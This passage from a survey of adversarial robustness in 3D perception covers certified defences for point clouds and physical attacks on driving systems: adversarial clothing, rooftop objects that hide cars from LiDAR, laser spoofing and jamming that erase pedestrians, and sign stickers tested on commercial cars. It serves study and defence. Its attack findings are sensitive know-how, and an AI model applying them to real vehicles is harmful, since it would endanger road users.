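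One weakness of random subsets is that each altered point turns up in many of them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, put every point in exactly one group. A hash function, which turns the point's coordinates into a practically random number, decides which of 400 groups it joins. The classifier labels each group and the majority wins. An added or deleted point affects one group, while a moved point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it joins. Since each affected group can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, the number of points covered is

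$$t = \Big\lfloor \frac{M_1 - M_2}{2\tau} \Big\rfloor$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the top two vote counts, and τ is now 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for moves. A tie-breaking rule can reduce the lead by one. If 300 groups say "chair" and 60 say "stool", the answer is safe from 120 added points or 60 moved ones.

On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% for 50 points altered in any way, and it took about half a second per object. The formula implies the same accuracy for 100 points that are only added or only deleted. The grouping is not random, so there is no risk of a false certificate. However, the classifier has to be trained on these small groups, which average just 25 points.

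### Why ordinary smoothing scored zero

Both papers report a certified accuracy of 0% for Gaussian smoothing in these tests. To get this figure they convert its L2 radius γ into a number of points. If no two positions in the space are more than η apart, moving $t$ points anywhere gives an L2 norm of at most $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so the radius covers

$$\Big\lfloor \frac{\gamma^2}{\eta^2} \Big\rfloor$$

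freely moved points. With γ = 0.5 and η = 2, this is 0.25/4, which rounds down to zero.

On ModelNet40, η is 2√3, or about 3.5, so the radius must reach 3.5 to cover even one point. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies that all agree, it reaches only about 1.6, so smoothing could only score zero at these settings. But a radius of 0.5 does cover a shift of 0.016 by every point in a 1,024-point cloud, and PointGuard and PointCert guarantee nothing against that. If every point moves even slightly, as in the shifting attacks in earlier sections, every subset contains altered points and the hash function sends the points to new groups.

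In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) try to combine voting with a guarantee against such shifts. Their method, FreqCert, groups points by how they relate to the smooth and rough parts of the shape, then takes a vote over 32 overlapping groups. They report guarantees against shifts with an L2 norm of up to 0.12, compared with 0.02 for Gaussian smoothing.

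Both figures need checking. FreqCert's formula limits how many points can change group, but points that stay in their group can still move, and the formula has no term for how that movement affects the classifier. The baseline also looks too weak. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports average radii of 0.07 to 0.10 for Gaussian smoothing on the same dataset, with four ordinary classifiers. FreqCert's baseline used σ = 0.5, a quarter of an object's width, which is probably too much noise for a classifier not trained with it.

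### Rotating and twisting the object

A small rotation moves nearly every point, so the total displacement quickly exceeds a certified L2 radius. 3DeformRS adds the noise to the rotation angle instead of the 3,072 coordinates. If it rotates the object by random angles between −λ and λ, no rotation smaller than $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$ can change the prediction, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes. With λ = 20° and a vote of 90% to 10%, this limit is 16°. The same approach covers twisting, tapering and shearing.

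For a 3° rotation of 1,024-point clouds around the vertical axis, 3DeformRS certified 100% of the objects that PointNet classified correctly. 3DCertify, an exact method, certified 37.1%, and its bounds get looser as the number of points grows. 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds to certify a 1° rotation with only 64 points, and 89,000 seconds for 10°. 3DeformRS takes about 40 seconds per noise level on the same processor, whatever the angle.

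PointNet's average certified rotation was 151° on ModelNet40, where training on rotated objects had made the task easier. It was only 17° on the real scans of ScanObjectNN, where PointNet had no such training. For each object, these results use the best of several noise levels, up to 18 in the comparison with 3DCertify. Each level defines a different voting classifier, so no single classifier has all the certificates. A rotation certificate also does not cover an attacker who rotates the object and moves one point.

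Schuchardt and Günnemann handle such combinations with classifiers whose answer doesn't depend on the object's position, orientation or point order. If an attacked cloud can be moved, turned or reordered until it falls within the certified radius of the original, the prediction cannot change. For example, shifting a whole 1,024-point cloud by 0.1 is a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.2, but subtracting the average shift reduces the norm to zero. If one point also moves by 0.05, the remaining norm is about 0.05.

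Schuchardt and Günnemann tested their new certificates with σ = 0.1 on perturbations of size 0.1 followed by a rotation. Ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing beyond 2°. On ModelNet40, a 2° rotation can shift a typical cloud by up to 0.67, about twice the largest radius that can be certified with 10,000 noisy copies. With the new certificates, the share of safe predictions barely changed for rotations up to 10°. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that their certificate for position is the best possible given only the vote shares, but they have no such result for point order. They also derived a stronger certificate for orientation, but it certified no additional samples in this test.

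### Certified limits and attack budgets

The table compares some of the largest certified limits with the budgets of common attacks. The first two rows are L2 norms.

| Change | Certified limit | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values, full Cityscapes image | 0.82 (77% accuracy) | 79 (every value by 8/255) |
| Shifts in a 1,024-point cloud | 0.12 (accuracy near zero) | 2.8 (every coordinate by 0.05) |
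| Added points | 100 of 10,000 (79%) | 100 of 1,024 |
| Deleted points | 150 of 2,048 (53.5%) | 200 of 1,024 |

For images, the gap is a factor of almost 100. An 8-bit Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values, and a radius of 0.82 covers a change of one brightness step in about 44,000 of them. Halmosi and Jelasity broke an undefended segmentation model with tiny changes, but even these can have an L2 norm of 2.8 on a full-size image.

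Certificates for added and deleted points come much closer to matching the size of the attacks. PointCert covers as many added points as Ji and colleagues' benchmark allows, though in clouds with ten times as many points. It would work poorly on clouds of 1,024 points, because its 400 groups would average fewer than three points each.

None of these methods covers trackers or LiDAR detectors. Smoothing would avoid one problem with LiDAR detectors, since it only counts outputs and needs no gradient across voxel boundaries. But 100 passes per scan are too many for a sensor that produces ten scans a second. For a tracker, the risk of error also adds up over time, so a 0.1% risk per frame becomes as much as 6% over 60 frames. The proof would also have to cover the tracker's memory of earlier frames.

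## Testing with physical objects and deployed systems

In nearly every attack so far, the attacker edited pixel values or point coordinates after the sensor had recorded them. Someone beside a road can change only the scene, and much of that change may be lost before it reaches the model.

### What gets lost on the way to the sensor

Suppose a 75 cm stop sign is 150 pixels wide in a camera image at 10 m. At 50 m it is 30 pixels wide, so each pixel averages over 2.5 cm of the sign and blurs any finer pattern. Viewing the sign at an angle compresses the pattern, sun and shade shift its colours, and printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can. A change of 8/255 would rarely survive these effects, so physical attackers use strong, visible patterns and limit the area they cover.

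An attacker who places an object in front of a LiDAR has even less control, because the sensor fires along fixed directions and the object only determines how far each beam travels. If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart, they are 14 cm apart at 20 m and 35 cm apart at 50 m. An object 1 m high then gets about seven rows of points at 20 m and about three at 50 m.

A physical object also stays in view for many frames, under conditions that keep changing, and may have to work in most of them.

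### Expectation over transformations

Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard remedy in 2017. Expectation over transformations (EOT) optimises the attack for many conditions at once:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\, t(x+\delta),\, y)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and $t$ is one random draw from it, such as a particular distance, angle, brightness and printing error. At each step the attacker simulates several draws, averages their gradients and updates the pattern once.

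An attacker who must succeed at every distance should optimise for the worst one. Suppose a detector reports a sign when its confidence exceeds 0.5. Pattern A lowers the confidence to 0.1 at 10 m but leaves it at 0.9 at 30 m, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 at both distances. Optimising for 10 m alone would select A, which fails at 30 m. EOT minimises the average confidence, which is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so it would select B. But a third pattern with confidences of 0.0 at 10 m and 0.7 at 30 m would beat B with an average of 0.35, even though the detector would still find the sign at 30 m.

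Athalye and colleagues used EOT to 3D-print a turtle that an image classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

### The first dispute about moving cars

In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial signs posed little danger to self-driving cars. A detector still found most of the altered stop signs they photographed from different distances and angles. A car sees a sign many times as it approaches, so an attack that works in only a few of those views has little effect. They also argued that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because detectors choose their own bounding boxes.

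EOT addressed the argument about changing views. Within months, Lu's own group made physical stop signs that fooled detectors, though these needed large, obvious patterns. Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI also lists ShapeShifter (2018) among the physical attacks on object detectors. Motion alone was therefore not a reliable defence, but these attacks targeted detectors on their own, not the complete system in a car.

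### Patches and clothing

Simen Thys and colleagues introduced AdvPatch, a printed patch that hides its wearer from person detectors. AdvTexture (2022) repeats a pattern across a whole outfit so it hides the wearer from several sides, and AdvCaT (2023) makes the pattern look like ordinary camouflage.

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the robust-backbone recipe for detectors to cover such attacks. In training, each labelled object has a 50% chance of getting a square patch at a random position, because a fixed position would let the detector infer the object's box from the patch. The method divides the patch into 64 cells, keeps the half with the largest gradients, and lets pixels there change by up to 64/255. For a square box, these cells cover about 8% of the object. The whole image also gets a perturbation of up to 4/255.

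The table gives AP50 for a Faster R-CNN detecting people. The clothing tests use 3D figures rendered into photographs, and the attacker has full knowledge of each defence. Jedi and SAC look for patches and mask them.

| Defence | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Robust-backbone recipe | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
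| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Masking helps against a patch but not against a whole outfit. In the clothing tests, the older recipe beat every defence designed for patches, even though its training used only changes of up to 4/255. On clean images, PBCAT scored 95.4 and the undefended detector scored 96.2.

Training on patches alone didn't help, scoring 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than no defence, and under 2 against adversarial clothing. Adding the faint whole-image perturbation raised the scores to 72.8 against AdvPatch, 24.9 against AdvTexture and 19.5 against AdvCaT. Selecting the most sensitive cells then raised AdvTexture to 63.3 (60.2 in the main results, apparently with the same settings) and AdvCaT to 56.4. Much of the protection against visible clothing therefore depends on training with perturbations too faint to print.

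The results on other detectors are less consistent. A DN-DETR trained with PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but 16.8 against AdvTexture. FCOS trained with the older recipe scored 29.9 against AdvPatch, while undefended FCOS scored 53.9. Either the recipe made FCOS more vulnerable to patches or the attack worked poorly on the undefended detector.

Li and colleagues' physical evidence for PBCAT is four videos of people in adversarial clothing. The undefended detector often missed the wearers and the PBCAT detector found them in most frames, but the paper gives no counts. The clothing also came from the original attack studies, so nobody had optimised it against PBCAT. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting errors weaken an attack. This is plausible for the pattern, but dusk and distance also weaken the detector.

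### Objects on car roofs

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a single object to hide any car carrying it on its roof. They started from a rounded shape, at most 1.4 m wide and 1 m high, calculated where laser beams would hit it, and added those points to KITTI scans. They then adjusted the shape to lower the confidence of every candidate box that overlapped the car, while penalizing rough surfaces.

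Tu and colleagues mainly targeted PIXOR, which records only whether each voxel contains a point, so no gradient reaches the object's shape. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best shapes and varies them at random. The object hid 77.3% of the cars that PIXOR had originally detected, compared with 57.5% for PointPillars and 32.3% for PointRCNN. PointRCNN was hardly affected when the car was near the sensor. Tu and colleagues suggest this is because it proposes a box for every point, so a nearby car has too many boxes to suppress.

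They also tried ordinary objects, whose surfaces the attacker could move by up to 3 cm. The table shows how often each object hid the car from PIXOR. For the last column, they retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs and then optimised new objects against it.

| Object | Ordinary shape | Adversarial shape | Adversarial, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% |
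| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% |

Even with no attacker, an ordinary couch on the roof hid nearly a quarter of the cars from the detector. KITTI contains few cars with roof loads, so the detector had little chance to learn what they look like. After retraining, every adversarial object hid fewer cars than its ordinary version had before retraining. The attack's success rate with the free-form object fell from 77.3% to 14.4%, and clean AP rose from 74.4 to 74.9. Adversarial training reduced the success rate to 10.8% but lowered AP by 0.4.

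This is good evidence that the attack mainly exploited a gap in the training data. Attacks could still exceed the remaining 14.4%, because a genetic search can miss better shapes and an attacker could put objects in places the training didn't cover.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, repeated the rooftop test on five detectors with a plain sphere as a control. On KITTI, the sphere reduced 3D AP by 10% to 26%, and their own optimised shapes reduced it by 17% to 44%. Their version of Tu and colleagues' attack reduced PV-RCNN's AP by only 7%, compared with 21% for the sphere. When they moved the objects to scans from the CARLA simulator, the sphere did about as much damage as the best optimised shape on three of the five detectors. Much of the apparent transfer to new scenes may therefore come from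 having any large object on the roof.

Both studies rely on simulated laser returns. Cheng and colleagues printed one object and fooled a real LiDAR system with it on a small car, but they present this as a demonstration and report no success rate. They also set the strength of every laser return to zero, whereas a real scan includes this value, which a detector may use to recognise materials.

### False LiDAR returns

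A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return. An attacker can use a second laser to send it false returns, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 m. Before 2023, researchers tested this attack almost entirely on one early sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. They could place about 200 false points, too few to imitate a whole car, so they looked for patterns that exploited weaknesses in the detector.

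In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine sensors with better equipment. On the VLP-16, they injected over 6,000 false points, three times as many as are needed to represent a nearby car. With that many points, an attacker can reproduce the shape of a car, so the attack works even if the detector makes no error in recognising shapes.

The VLP-16 was also the only sensor on which the researchers could arrange false points into a chosen shape. Many newer sensors fire at slightly random times, which scatters the false points, or mark their pulses so that they can recognise their own. Manufacturers added both features to stop sensors interfering with each other. To estimate the effect of random timing on PointPillars, the researchers added the timing errors they had measured to simulated fake cars.

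| Training data | Fake car accepted, fixed timing | Fake car accepted, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

Random timing gave little or no protection to the models trained on Lyft and nuScenes, which often reported a car from as few as 10 points. A detector trained on sparse scans may have to rely on so few points to find distant cars.

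In some of the successes, the detector may have reported cars in the noise rather than recognised the fake one, because any overlap with the intended position counted as a success. The success rate against the KITTI model was 2% when random timing typically shifted points by 1.5 m, but 60% with shifts of up to 191 m.

Attacks that remove objects don't need to predict the sensor's timing, because they flood the sensor with pulses that replace the real points with scattered noise. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a car that a person drove at up to 60 km/h. Earlier tests had not exceeded 5 km/h. The table shows how often the detector missed a pedestrian at 60 km/h. The rate without an attack is calculated from the published detection rates. The Horizon sensor uses random timing, and the AT128 marks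 its pulses.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The Horizon results are strong evidence of a danger. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 m, and the car travels another 17 m for every second before the brakes act, so a detector that first finds the pedestrian at 20 m is too late. The AT128 results are weaker evidence at 20 to 30 m, because the detector missed the pedestrian as often without the attack as with it.

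In another test, a vehicle running the open-source software Autoware.ai drove itself towards an inflatable car at 5 km/h. It normally stopped 7 m short, but under attack it hit the inflatable car. A false wall also made the vehicle stop while travelling at 15 km/h. The vehicle had an older sensor, and its software detected objects by grouping nearby points, without a neural network. Adversarial training can't prevent failures like the collision, because the real points never reach the detector. Sato and colleagues recommend stronger random timing and pulse marking, checks for the scattered pattern that an attack leaves, and slowing down when the sensor seems unreliable.

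Jamming leaves almost no trace of the scene in a LiDAR point cloud, so *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) uses the sensor's full recorded signal to recover the scene. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used false LiDAR returns to disrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. The attack worked even in cities and indoors, where earlier versions had often failed because landmarks are plentiful. Their defence detects the attack and limits the error using motion sensors that vehicles already carry.

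*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes attacks from outside the sensor as hard to sustain because they need precise aim and continuous contact, and studies malware inside the sensor instead. The 60 km/h test weakens the claim about aim, although it took place on a flat, straight road.

### Adversarial signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether this result is typical. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and optimised each on two public detectors. Using only the signs each car could recognise, they tested 30 combinations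 of attack, detector, car and sign, three times each, at 5 mph in sunny weather.

Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The original papers' rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. RP2, which had the lowest reported rate (18.9%), fooled this car with one version of its sticker, while FTE, which had the highest (89.8%), failed on every car.

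Three of the four cars store a sign's location after it disappears from view. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. These three still responded as if the sign were there, long after a tracker would have deleted it.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must prevent detection throughout the approach. To make it report a false sign, one brief success may be enough. If the approach has $m$ segments and the attack succeeds in segment $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances are

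$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five segments, it hides a sign in all five 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one 97% of the time. An average over frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to printed signs photographed from up to 30 m away. Even when the attacker had full access to the detector, RP2's estimated success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's estimated success rate for creating false signs was 87.6%. As with the odds of deleting a track, the estimates for hiding signs are too low if successes cluster. The number of segments is also uncertain. At 30 mph, a 30 m approach has about two segments if the car needs a full second to memorise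 a sign, but 45 if it needs only a twentieth of a second.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of signs may be a major reason why the attacks failed on commercial cars. Their results give this only limited support, because the car without this memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks and the only car that any attack fooled has it. A simpler explanation is that most stickers didn't transfer to the cars' recognition models. Testing unaltered signs with plain stickers, and recording how long each car must view a sign to memorise it, would help distinguish these explanations.

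The sample is small as well. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four. They also didn't test the cars against false signs, which their analysis suggests are the more dangerous attack.

### How much the danger matters

These results support part of Lu and colleagues' 2017 argument. Features of the whole system, such as a memory for signs, can make it much harder to hide a sign, but the same memory helps an attacker make a false sign appear. Random LiDAR timing blocks carefully drawn fake objects but doesn't stop an attacker from erasing real ones.

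Another objection is that attackers have easier options. Justin Gilmer and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Sato and colleagues reply that an attacker might want to discredit self-driving technology, and that a laser attack, unlike throwing rocks, targets that technology directly. Researchers ran all the trials in this section, so the trials show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often anyone tries.

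The rooftop results matter even if nobody attacks a car, because people carry couches and canoes on top of their cars. An adversarial search can find objects like these that are missing from the training data before the gap causes an accident.

The usual scores don't measure how dangerous an error is. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, note that average precision penalises a missed object about equally whether it is close to the car or far away. One alternative, PKL, compares the route a planner would choose using the detector's output with the route it would choose using the true objects. It therefore penalises missing a pedestrian in the car's path much more than missing another car that doesn't affect the route. But PKL needs a trained planner, whose own mistakes can distort the score.
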